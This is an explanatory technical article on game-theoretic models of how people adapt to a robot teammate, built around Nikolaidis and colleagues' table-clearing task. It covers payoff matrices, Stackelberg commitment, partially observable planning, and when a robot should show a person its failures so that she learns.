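# How people adapt to a robot or AI teammate: best-response models and the evidence

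## Background: a person and a robot playing the same game

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work together, and the right move for each depends on what the other does. People often start with a wrong idea of what the robot can do, partly because few have worked with one and partly because popular culture has given them expectations. They correct this idea as they watch the robot succeed and fail, though maybe only for the things they have watched. Roboticists have tried to describe this process mathematically so that a robot can account for it when planning. One way is to treat the person and the robot as two players in a game.

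### Clearing a table

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, build their model around a household job in which a person and a robot clear cups and bottles off a table. The person can put blue cups in a blue bin, move any of the bins, or empty a bottle of its water. The robot can stay idle, or pick up bottles and carry them to a red bin. The pair repeat the job over several rounds, and the score for each round is roughly the number of objects that end up in the bins.

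At the start, the person does not know two important facts about the robot. First, the robot has no information about where a green bin is on the table, so when it reaches for a bottle it may hit that bin, which then pushes the blue bin off the table. Second, the robot's motors cannot supply enough torque (turning force at the joints) to lift the bottle farthest from its base at arm's length, because that bottle is full of water. When the robot tries, the control software aborts and the robot stops moving. The person could easily prevent both failures by moving a bin and emptying the bottle, but she has no reason to do either until she knows there is a problem.

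The table below gives the scores. Each column adds a chore to those in the previous column, so in the last column the person clears the cups, moves the bin and empties the bottle.

| Robot's action | Clear cups | Also move the bin | Also empty the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the robot stays idle, the two cups reach their bin and the score is 2 whatever the person does. If it goes for the closest bottle while the blue bin is in the way, the bin falls with the cups in it and only the bottle counts. If the bin is out of the way, the team gets the bottle and both cups. If the robot tries for both bottles while the far one is still full, it fails, and Nikolaidis and colleagues score the round as 0. They do this even in the middle column, where the cups would seem safe in their bin, so the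 zeros partly reflect a decision to treat a stopped robot as a failed round. Both cups and both bottles end up where they belong only when the person has done all three chores.

### The table as a game

Game theorists call such a table a payoff matrix, usually written R. The robot chooses a row, the person chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the team's reward. Most two-player games need two matrices because the players want different things. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), for example, uses a matrix R for one player and a matrix C for the other. In table clearing, both players share the same payoffs, so neither can gain by bluffing. If both knew the whole matrix, they would play the bottom right corner every round and collect 4 each time. They get less only when someone lacks information or they fail to coordinate.

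A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. The person's best response to each robot action is the choice with the highest payoff in that row. If the robot picks up the closest bottle, she should move the bin, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Emptying the far bottle as well adds nothing. If the robot goes for both bottles, she should do all three chores. If it stays idle, all her choices are equally good. The robot's best response to each of her choices is the action with the highest payoff in that column. It should stay idle if she will only clear cups, take the closest bottle if she will also move the bin, and take both bottles if she will empty the far one too.

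A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, or just "equilibrium", if each action is a best response to the other, so that neither player can do better by changing course alone. This small matrix has three equilibria in which nobody randomises, worth 2, 3 and 4. The corner worth 4 is an equilibrium, but so is the pair worth 2, in which the robot is idle and the person only clears cups. If the robot alone starts picking up bottles, the score drops to 1 or 0, and if the person alone starts moving bins, it stays at 2. A team can therefore remain at this equilibrium indefinitely and earn half of what it could, even though both members are choosing sensibly given what the other is doing.

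In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) points out that most real problems have several equilibria, and that without some way of signalling, nobody can tell which one the players will settle on. Searching for them all is also too slow in most cases, and people do not choose with perfect rationality. So instead of relying on equilibria, he makes specific assumptions about how the person behaves and computes what the robot should do under them.

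The most important assumption Nikolaidis and colleagues make here is that the robot moves first. They make it the leader in a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, where one player commits to an action and the other sees it before responding. If the person knew the true payoffs, the robot could predict her response to each of its three actions, calculate that they lead to payoffs of 2, 3 and 4, and pick up both bottles, so the two poorer equilibria would no longer be a problem.

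But she does not know the true payoffs. Someone who has never seen the bin fall or the robot stall will clear cups whatever the robot does, and against that person the three rows are worth 2, 1 and 0. The action that was best is now the worst, though the true payoffs are the same. The accuracy of a leader's prediction therefore depends on how well it models what the follower thinks the payoffs are.

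### What a leader gains by committing

Going first can help even against an opponent. In *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, An and Tambe give a small example in which the two players have separate payoffs. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

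If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader should play a, which pays her more than b in both columns. The follower can work this out, so he plays c and she gets 3. If she instead commits to b where he can see it, he plays d, which pays him 2 instead of 0. She then gets 4, even though b is her worse action in both columns. She does better still by committing to a coin flip between a and b. The follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so he still plays d, and she averages 4.5.

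She can increase the probability of playing a to two-thirds. At that point the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the leader gets about 4.67 if he chooses d. The usual definition of a solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the reply that is best for the leader. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) defend this assumption in *Stackelberg Security Games* on the ground that the leader can usually shift her mix slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply she wants. Conitzer notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a leader's optimal mix is also a subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which every choice is optimal at the moment the player makes it) of a larger game that includes the order of moves.

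Both complications mostly disappear when the person and the robot share payoffs. No mixture of rows can average more than the 4 in the corner, so the robot gains nothing from randomising when the person knows the matrix. Any two replies that tie for her also tie for the robot.

Engineers now use the same two-step calculation for cars. For each action the leading vehicle could take, the controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the other vehicle's best reply. It then picks the action that leaves the leader best off after that reply. The controller uses costs where the table-clearing model uses rewards, and it breaks ties in the leader's favour. The calculation is trivial for a matrix with nine entries. On a road, the planner has to solve one optimisation inside another while the car is moving. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game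 Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as computationally challenging.

### Planning when the person changes

So far the robot has played only one round. Over several rounds, it also has to consider that what it does now may change what the person does next. The standard tool for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so earlier history can be ignored. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

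When the number of rounds is fixed, the best policy can be found by working backwards. In the last round, the robot chooses the action with the highest reward. In the round before, it adds each action's immediate reward to the value of the state that action is likely to lead to, and chooses the action with the highest total. The same calculation is repeated back to the first round. In table clearing, the objects start every round in the same arrangement, so the state that changes between rounds is what the person has learned about the robot. An action with a low immediate reward can still be the best choice if what she learns from it raises the rewards in later rounds enough.

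The robot cannot see what the person has learned. A partially observable Markov decision process handles this by treating part of the state as hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities after every observation. Suppose the blue bin fell in the last round. If the person now moves it aside before the robot reaches out, she has probably understood what went wrong; if she leaves it, the probability that she understood should drop. Some actions are therefore worth taking partly to learn from her reaction. Planning becomes much harder, because the policy has to cover every combination of probabilities the robot might arrive at. Nikolaidis uses the mixed-observability version as a compromise for robots that must work out how willing a person is to adapt to them. In this version, the physical situation is visible and only the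 person's state is hidden.

### From airport patrols to household robots

The leader-follower part of the model comes from security. A police force with too few officers to guard everything has to decide what to leave unguarded, and an attacker can watch the patrols before choosing a target. The police are therefore the leader and the attacker is the follower. The solution is to randomise the schedule, so that even an attacker who studies it for months can't learn where the officers will be on a given day. A program called ARMOR has drawn up such schedules for road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted systems built on the same idea.

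Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. The best schedule covers the targets about 50, 33, 50 and 66 per cent of the time. With the payoffs they assume, an attacker expects to gain zero from any of the four, so more surveillance will not reveal a weak spot. The defender may also be unsure what type of attacker is watching. *Playing games for security*, by Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, gives an exact algorithm for games in which the leader faces one of several types of adversary.

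Nikolaidis and colleagues kept the order of moves, in which the follower observes and then responds. Security researchers had experts write down the payoffs, and Nikolaidis and colleagues kept this practice by assuming that the robot has the true payoff matrix from the start. But they put the players on the same side and let the follower's understanding of the payoffs improve from one round to the next.

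In the security literature, Sinha and colleagues describe models for poachers and other less careful offenders, who do not reliably pick the optimal target. In these models the attacker chooses at random, but is more likely to choose a target that is more attractive or less protected. The table-clearing model assumes that the person always chooses the action she believes is best, so her mistakes come only from wrong beliefs about the payoffs, though it isn't obvious why people clearing tables should be better optimisers than poachers.

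The other half of the background is a change in what roboticists wanted a robot to do about people. For a long time the aim was a robot that adapts to the person. In Nikolaidis's earlier work on manufacturing, the worker's preference set the goal and the robot had to learn it. One method, cross-training, borrowed an exercise from human teams: the worker and the robot practised the task in a virtual environment and then swapped roles, so that the robot could see how the worker wanted its part done. Another sorted workers into a few types by the way they did the job, treated a new worker's type as a hidden state, and let the robot infer it. (The thesis calls this arrangement "leader-follower" as well, with the person as the leader, which is the reverse of the game above.)

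A robot that only adapts to its partner will do badly at clearing the table. If the person clears only the cups, the robot would adapt by staying idle, and the team would score 2 in every round. Yet the robot has information that she lacks, and Nikolaidis argues that such a robot should act as an equal partner and guide her towards a better way of doing the job. He compares this to steering an underactuated system, a machine with some parts that the controller can move only by moving others. In his first model of this kind, the bounded-memory model, the person has some probability of switching to the robot's plan. This doesn't quite describe the table-clearing task, because a person who has watched the blue bin fall will probably move it next time but still has no idea that the far bottle is too heavy. The 2017 model, which Nikolaidis and colleagues later tested with human subjects, is meant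 to describe someone who has learned one of these facts but not the other.

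## A person who responds best to mistaken payoffs

Nikolaidis and colleagues give this half-informed person her own matrix, R^H, of the payoffs she believes are correct. The robot knows the true matrix, R. In each round she sees which row the robot plays and takes the action with the highest entry in that row of R^H, but the team receives the corresponding payoff in R.

Let r_{k,j} be the true payoff when the robot plays row k and the person plays column j. Two numbers then describe each row:

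R_k = the highest true payoff in row k

C_k = r_{k,c}, where c is the column with the highest entry in row k of R^H

R_k is the team's payoff from a row once she knows that row. C_k is the team's payoff while she is still mistaken, which is the true payoff in the column she believes is best. C_k cannot exceed R_k, because R_k is the maximum of the same row. For a person who starts out clearing only the cups, the table-clearing payoffs give these values.

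| Robot's action | R_k (she knows the row) | C_k (she clears only cups) | Cost of her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick up both bottles | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In this task, the row with the highest possible payoff is also the one where her ignorance reduces the payoff most, but this could easily be untrue of other tasks.

Only her choice of column enters C_k, so R^H can be badly wrong without doing harm. If she thought an empty bottle would bring the team 40 points and a full one 10, she would empty the bottle and the team would still get its 4 points.

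The definition has a small gap because it does not break ties. A person who trusts the robot completely expects three objects in the bins when it goes for the closest bottle, whether or not she moves anything, so her believed payoffs for that row are 3, 3 and 3. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that she begins by clearing only cups. A small penalty for effort would give the same result. If each extra chore lowers her payoff by 0.1, the row becomes 3, 2.9 and 2.8, and she clears only the cups.

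### When she learns, and how the robot finds out

Each time the robot plays a row that she does not yet know, she learns its true payoffs with probability α. Otherwise she keeps her old beliefs. Learning a row means learning the payoffs of all her actions, including those she has not tried. If she clears only the cups and sees the blue bin fall off the edge, she observes a payoff of 1. To learn the row, she must also work out that moving the bin would have given a payoff of 3. So α is the chance that she diagnoses the failure correctly, and it is probably higher when a bin falls, because she can see the cause, than when a motor cuts out. Nikolaidis and colleagues use a single α for every row and set it at 0.9 for table clearing. They conjecture that their results would still hold with a separate value for each row.

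The model has three versions, which differ in when she learns and in how the robot finds out whether she has. In the version most favourable to the team, she may learn as soon as the robot moves, before she acts. She sees the arm swing towards the green bin, realises what is about to happen and moves the blue one in time. The first time the robot plays an unfamiliar row, the team can expect αR_k + (1 − α)C_k. For both bottles this is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. The robot can tell from the score whether she has learned.

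In the other two versions she learns only from the outcome, after acting. The first attempt at an unfamiliar row therefore always earns C_k, so the first attempt at both bottles earns nothing, and α matters only from the next attempt on. In one of these versions the robot knows before its next move whether she has learned, because it has asked her or read the answer from her face and head movements. In the other it has to play the row again and watch how she replies.

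This last version is the hardest to plan for, because what she knows is a hidden state. But the probability that she knows a row can take only three values:

- It is 0 until the robot has played the row.
- It is α once she has watched one failure.
- It becomes 1 if she gives the right reply when the robot plays the row again, since in this model she could only have got there by learning.

If she gives the wrong reply, she evidently had not learned before this round, so the probability that she has learned drops to 0. But she has now watched the robot fail a second time and had another chance to learn, which brings the probability back to α. The same happens after every later failure, so the robot does not need to count failures.

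Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore label each row 0 for not learned, ψ for unknown or 1 for learned, and a label of 1 never changes back. A robot about to clear the table with a new partner starts at (0, 0, 0). It goes for both bottles and the state becomes (0, 0, ψ). When it goes for both again, the last label turns to 1 with probability 0.9 and stays at ψ with probability 0.1. The expected payoff of that second attempt is 3.6.

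Each row can have any of the three labels, independently of the others, so m robot actions give 3^m states. Three actions give 27 states, ten give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. If the robot can always tell whether she has learned, it doesn't need the label ψ, and the number falls to 2^m. That number still doubles with each extra action, but in this case the robot's best policy has a simple form, so the robot doesn't have to go through every state.

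### One row or the whole matrix

*Modeling Human Adaptation in Repeated Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis and Srinivasa, 2017), a two-page summary of the model, uses "partial adaptation" for a person who changes what she does because of the robot's actions but does not adopt the robot's whole plan. In the formal model, she learns at most the row the robot has just played. The alternative is complete adaptation, in which, with probability α, she learns every row of R from one observed action, including rows the robot has never played.

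Partial and complete adaptation can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the robot picks up the closest bottle once and the blue bin falls. The forecast for doing it again is the same under both assumptions, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. For picking up both bottles, the forecast is 0 under partial adaptation, because she has never seen the robot stall, and 3.6 under complete adaptation. A robot that relies on complete adaptation is in effect using the fallen bin to teach her about the heavy bottle.

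Complete adaptation is sometimes a reasonable assumption. If all of a robot's failures had one visible cause, such as a camera facing the wrong way, a person who spotted it could predict the failures she had not seen. The two failures in table clearing have unrelated causes, so the task suits the partial model well.

### Wrong beliefs and noisy choices

A common way to allow for human error is to assume that the person has the right payoffs but chooses among her options imperfectly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the standard version, the Boltzmann model. For options with payoffs r_1, r_2 and so on, the probability that she picks option j is

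P(j) = exp(β r_j) / [exp(β r_1) + exp(β r_2) + …]

The coefficient β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the best option approaches 100%. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who is satisfied with a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which requires the fewest assumptions about her beyond that margin. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

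When the robot attempts both bottles, the true payoffs are 0, 0 and 4. Under the formula, she then does all three chores 33 per cent of the time at β = 0, 79 per cent at β = 0.5 and 96 per cent at β = 1. A noisy chooser makes the fewest mistakes where a mistake would lose her the most payoff. The person in the best-response model gets this row wrong every time until she learns it, however much payoff she loses. One demonstration may correct her mistake permanently, but showing a noisy chooser the true payoffs doesn't change her choices, because she already knows them.

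A robot that uses the noisy model for a person with mistaken beliefs will predict her actions poorly. Consider someone who clears only the cups each time the robot goes for both bottles. If the robot assumes that she knows the true payoffs, the best-fitting β is 0, the lowest value the model allows. The robot will then predict that she is equally likely to take each of her three actions, although she has done the same thing in every round. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, so a low value means that the model fits her badly, whether or not she is irrational. This interpretation is more accurate here, but the robot still can't tell from it what she thinks the payoffs are.

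The Boltzmann model was made for choices among separate options, such as those in a row of a payoff matrix. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that it comes from econometrics, where people make such choices, and that it suits continuous movements poorly, but that objection does not apply here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more relevant objection that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Acting on a wrong belief about a motor is a good example of a failure that noise does not explain.

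We can combine the two approaches by putting the believed payoffs into the formula in place of the true ones. The person then makes systematic errors from R^H and random errors from β. Recent proposals already mix several sources of error. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for instance, the robot models a person who acts partly from habit and partly by a Boltzmann choice, and whose estimate of each action's value depends on what she believes other people will do.

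### When the robot is the one who does not know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also describes a game in which a person and a robot share payoffs, but in this one only the person knows what the payoffs are. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what she wants and which the robot can't observe. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Its mistakes lower her payoff as much as its own, so she has a reason to teach it even when teaching is not the most efficient way to do her own part.

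In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values them at θ and 1 − θ apiece. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, she likes staples very slightly better, and if she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely, and assumed she was choosing this way, would conclude that θ was below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but a robot that interprets this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

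In table clearing, the robot can accept a poor round so that its partner does better later. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that their model reverses the roles in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but the learners also learn differently. The robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning revises its opinion about θ after every action, and since θ affects all the payoffs, one action can change its estimates of all of them. The person in the best-response model either learns the right reply to one row or does not. This is a much cruder model of learning, but the robot needs only one number, α, to predict it.

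The two models also differ in what the learner doesn't know. θ describes what the person wants, while the errors in R^H concern what the robot can do. A household robot might well face both problems at once, knowing more than its owner about its motors and less about whether she minds a few cups left on the table.

Later work has varied these assumptions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the person's full information to reduce the computation exponentially, and their method no longer requires her to be rational. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) has a leader who commits to a policy first, as the table-clearing robot does. That robot is also the better informed player, but this leader does not know the shared reward and must work it out from how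 the follower responds.

### How far the premises hold

The model requires the person to see the robot's move before she chooses her own. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) surveys several such models, including one of drivers who respond to an autonomous car, and acknowledges that they give the person access to the robot's planned movements. In table clearing, the person has to move the bin before the arm gets there, so she responds when the movement has only just begun. At that point, a robot reaching for the closest bottle may look the same whether or not it will go on to the other one. If she guesses the wrong row, her response will be wrong for a reason unrelated to R^H.

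Robots can help prevent such mistakes. Dragan describes an arm that exaggerates its path to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, and people identified the goal sooner when it did. She also describes plans whose first step leaves only one sensible way to continue. Both give up some efficiency to make the rest of the movement clear. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* has the robot commit in advance to a limited set of actions, so that a model of the person can include what the robot has led her to expect. In a kitchen, the robot might only need to announce which bottles it is going for.

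The premise that she always picks the best action given her beliefs is harder to defend. Dragan's own work on handovers starts from the observation that people are short-sighted. They take a mug from the robot in whatever way is most comfortable, even if they will have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. Short-sightedness matters less in table clearing, where each round starts afresh. But a person with doubts about the robot might empty the far bottle just in case, or move a bin to find out whether it makes a difference. The best-response person does neither, because R^H has a single number for each pair of actions and doesn't represent uncertainty about that number.

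One argument for the premise is that the gaps between payoffs in this task are wide, so a moderately careful person will rarely slip once she knows the row. At β = 1 she would get the both-bottles row wrong about 4 per cent of the time. The premise also keeps the planning manageable, since the three labels depend on it. Suppose instead that a person who knows a row still gets it wrong one time in ten, and a person who doesn't know it always gets it wrong. If the probability that she knows the row starts at 0.9, one wrong reply lowers it to about 0.47, rather than to 0 as it would under the premise. Her next chance to learn raises it to about 0.95, and after another wrong reply and another chance to learn it is about 0.96. The robot would have to track a different number for each history, which the labels were meant to avoid.

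She also never forgets. When Nikolaidis introduces the bounded-memory model in the same thesis, he argues that people do not have perfect recall and lets them act only on the last few steps, so it is odd that he assumes the opposite a few pages later. Perfect recall is probably a harmless assumption for a task of three rounds in one sitting. It would matter for a robot that someone uses once a week, especially for failures she saw long ago and has not seen since. A version with forgetting would need a chance of a row going from "learned" back to "unknown", and the robot could no longer rely on her knowing a row she had once learned.

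The claim that seeing one action teaches her nothing about the others is plainly false of real people. A person who has watched the blue bin fall when the robot reached for one bottle will surely move it when the robot reaches for two. Yet the model predicts the right payoff, because a stalled robot scores 0 even when she has moved the bin. If the two cups had counted, what she learned from the closest bottle would have raised the payoff of the other row from 0 to 2, and the model would still have predicted 0.

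Knowledge can also spread through speech. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a robot's conversational speech changes how capable people think it is at physical tasks, but they leave the extension to future work. Other researchers have since modelled beliefs that change gradually and carry over from one action to another.

Finally, the robot has to know both matrices, and experts have to write down R, which is demanding. In table clearing, the researchers knew where the green bin was, though the robot did not, and they put the collision into the matrix. The robot would have no such entry for a weakness its designers had not noticed, so it could not plan to reveal that weakness. Dragan goes further and argues that designers are so bad at specifying what they want that a robot should treat its own reward function as uncertain.

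The robot needs to know only which column the person will choose in each row, which is less than knowing R^H itself. In the experiment, it was enough to guess that everyone starts by clearing only cups. Nikolaidis concedes in the thesis that people vary a great deal and that a robot usually won't know in advance what a new partner is like. The robot could play a row and see what she does, but that uses up a round and shows her response to only one row. In the versions where she learns from the outcome, she may also respond differently the next time the robot plays that row.

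### One action, several beliefs

Watching her reply has a deeper limitation. Suppose three people see the robot reach for the closest bottle. Anna thinks the robot is careful and will get the bottle into its bin without touching anything else. Ben thinks it will fail to grip the bottle but do no damage. Carla thinks it will sweep the blue bin off the table wherever she puts it. With 0.1 subtracted for each extra chore, their believed payoffs for this row are as follows.

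| | Clear cups | Also move the bin | Also empty the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: the robot will succeed | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Ben: the robot will miss the bottle | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Carla: the bin will fall regardless | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

All three clear the cups and leave the bin, and the team scores 1. C_k is the same for each of them, so the robot loses nothing in this round by being unable to tell them apart. It can conclude from their choice only that each believes clearing the cups is at least as good as the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues show that one can only ever infer a set of inequalities that the payoffs must satisfy from the choices of a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise note that many reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour.

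Random errors can sometimes help a robot, because how often a person makes each mistake shows how much worse she thinks it is. They would not help here, because the three rows differ only by a constant, and adding a constant to every payoff leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. A robot could not tell Anna, Ben and Carla apart by their noisy choices in this row, however long it watched.

The model gives Anna and Carla the same α, but they would learn differently. Anna did not expect the bin to fall, so she has good reason to ask what went wrong. Carla did expect it to fall, so she is less likely to wonder whether moving the bin would have saved it, and she may need to see someone else move it first.

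Right actions can have more than one explanation too. In the experiment, the robot went for both bottles in the first round with eleven of the participants. Three of them emptied the far bottle, although they could not have known that this was necessary, and said they had done it because there was enough time. A robot that saw them do the same in the next round would label the row as learned, and might predict their actions wrongly if they were busier in the third.

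*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar trial, in which the robot keeps an estimate of how likely its partner is to help when asked. After she turned down two requests in a row, the estimate fell to 5 per cent. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors. She agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. The robot had treated her refusals as unwillingness, but she may have thought that it could do the cutting itself. She may also have agreed later because she was tired of saying no, and one trial is not enough to tell.

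## When the robot should reveal what it can do and when it should just act

If a robot goes for both bottles with a partner who has never seen it fail, the team gives up the 2 points it would have earned had the robot stayed idle. But the partner may learn to empty the far bottle, and the team can then earn 4 points in each later round. The robot can calculate whether these later points outweigh the 2 points lost.

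### One lesson against playing safe

In one version of the model, she learns only from the outcome, after acting, and the robot finds out before its next move whether she has learned. The team can get a safe payoff S in every round without teaching her anything, so playing safe for the n remaining rounds earns nS.

Suppose the robot instead plays row k, which she does not know. The team gets C_k in this round because she responds wrongly. With probability α she learns the row, and the team gets R_k in each of the n − 1 rounds that remain. Otherwise the robot goes back to the safe payoff. The expected total is

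C_k + (n − 1)[αR_k + (1 − α)S]

This is more than nS when

α(n − 1)(R_k − S) > S − C_k

The right-hand side is the number of points the team gives up in this round to teach her the row. On the left, R_k − S is the extra payoff per round once she knows the row, n − 1 is the number of rounds in which the team can collect it, and α is the probability that she learns. In the last round the left-hand side is zero, so the robot should never give up points to teach her then. Nikolaidis and colleagues use the same comparison in their proofs, where the safe option is a row that she already knows.

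For the table-clearing task, the next table gives the expected total for each action the robot could take now, assuming α = 0.9 and the best choices afterwards.

| Robot's action now | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left | 4 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 9.86 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 11.56 |

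With two rounds left, she could use the lesson only once. Going for both bottles earns 0 now and an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 in the last round, slightly less than the 4 points from staying idle twice. With three rounds left, she could use it twice, so going for both bottles earns an average of 2 × 3.8 = 7.6, compared with 6 from staying idle. The robot should therefore go for both bottles, even though it knows that this first attempt will fail. If she learns, it should keep going for both. If she doesn't, it should stay idle for the last two rounds.

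With four rounds left, it is worthwhile for the robot to try again after a failed lesson, which adds 0.16 points to the 11.4 that a single attempt would be worth. The inequality leaves out second attempts but still correctly determines whether the robot should teach, because when teaching is only just worthwhile, trying again with one round fewer is not.

For both kinds of failure in this task, the points lost in teaching the lesson equal the points gained per round. Going for the closest bottle loses 1 point up front and gains 1 point a round, while going for both bottles loses 2 and gains 2. The inequality therefore becomes n − 1 > 1/α in either case. Because going for both bottles doubles the loss and the gain, it is the best of the three actions when the inequality holds and the worst when it doesn't.

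With three rounds left, all three actions give 6 when α, the person's chance of learning, is 0.5, and failing first is best when α is higher. Nikolaidis and colleagues could therefore have overestimated α by a wide margin, and failing first would still have been the right plan. A lesson is worthwhile only with at least six rounds left if the person has a one-in-four chance of learning, and at least twelve if the chance is one in ten. With two rounds left, all three actions give 4 even if the person is certain to learn.

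A home robot will rarely know how many rounds are left. If the person might stop at any time for reasons unrelated to what the robot does, the expected number of further rounds replaces n − 1 in the inequality. With α = 0.9, the robot needs to expect just over 1.1 more rounds after this one.

### A person who understands before she acts

The robot has much less to lose if she may learn as soon as it moves. The condition for playing an unfamiliar row is then

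αn(R_k − S) > (1 − α)(S − C_k)

The team now loses reward only if she fails to understand. If she does understand, it gains in this round as well as later ones. With one round left and α = 0.9, going for both bottles is worth 3.6 points, going for the closest bottle 2.8 and staying idle 2. Going for both is therefore the best action even in the last round, when teaching her has no future value. Over three rounds it is worth about 11.56 out of a possible 12 points, compared with 7.6 if she learns only from the outcome. The difference is nearly 4 points, roughly what the team earns from one successful round with both bottles.

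The right version depends on the failure. The person may be able to see that an arm is about to hit a bin, but can't tell from watching it move that its motors are too weak. So 7.6 is probably the better estimate for the far bottle.

### Why the robot stays with a row she knows

Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, then once she has learned a row, an optimal robot plays the best row she knows until the end. One lemma covers a person who learns before acting, and another covers a person who learns afterwards. In this model, a series of lessons is therefore never the best plan, even when the robot has several things to teach. For example, an optimal robot would not begin with the closest bottle, where failure loses less, and move on to both bottles once she has learned to move the bin.

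The proof works by contradiction. Call the better-paying row 1 and the other row 2, so that R_1 > R_2. Suppose the robot has taught her row 2 and, with n rounds left, wants to leave it for row 1. Row 2 is now its safe option, so for a person who learns after acting, the move makes sense only if

α(n − 1)(R_1 − R_2) > R_2 − C_1

One round earlier, the loss on the right-hand side was the same, but the left-hand side was larger by α(R_1 − R_2) because she would have had one more round to use what she learned. So if she already knew row 2 by then, the robot should have switched in that round. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the one in which the robot taught her row 2.

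In that round she knew neither row. Either lesson had the same chance, 1 − α, of teaching her nothing and leaving the robot where it was, so those outcomes cancel when we compare the two. In what remains, teaching row 1 comes out ahead by at least

αR_1 + (1 − α)R_2 − C_2

This is positive, because C_2 is no higher than R_2, and R_1 is higher than both. A plan that teaches row 2 and later abandons it therefore cannot be optimal. Nikolaidis explains this informally in a margin note to the thesis. If a robot has to choose between an action that gives up a lot for a high reward and one that gives up little for a low reward, it should take the first as early as possible, while there is time to benefit from it.

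With six rounds left and α = 0.9, going for both bottles at once is worth about 19.6 points, compared with about 16.6 for starting with the closest bottle and then moving on to both.

This result relies on two assumptions that would often be false in a kitchen. One is that an easy lesson doesn't prepare her for a harder one. Teachers usually start with something simple because it makes the rest easier to learn. In the model, though, she learns each row separately and with the same α, so the order of the lessons affects only how much time is left to use them.

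The lemma also assumes that she starts out knowing none of the rows that need teaching. Suppose someone else's robot has already taught her to move the bin, and there are five rounds left. Staying with the closest bottle earns 15. Going for both earns 0 in the first round and 4 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3) = 15.6 over the other four, so the robot should give up a row that she knows. A robot that applied the lemma without considering what its partner had learned elsewhere would wrongly stay with the closest bottle.

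### Planning one round at a time

The lemmas make the calculation short. Once she has learned a row, there is nothing left to plan, because n remaining rounds are worth n times the payoff of the best row she knows. The robot has to plan only for the case in which she has learned nothing yet. Let V(n) be the expected total in that case with n rounds left, so that V(0) = 0. If she learns after acting, V(n) is the highest value, over all rows k, of

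C_k + α(n − 1)R_k + (1 − α)V(n − 1)

If she learns before acting, the expression is

αnR_k + (1 − α)[C_k + V(n − 1)]

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that she learns nothing from an idle robot, so staying idle is worth 2 + V(n − 1) in either version. The robot computes V for one round left and works up. In the version where she learns after acting, staying idle is best with one or two rounds left, so V(1) = 2 and V(2) = 4. With three rounds left, going for both bottles is best, so V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6.

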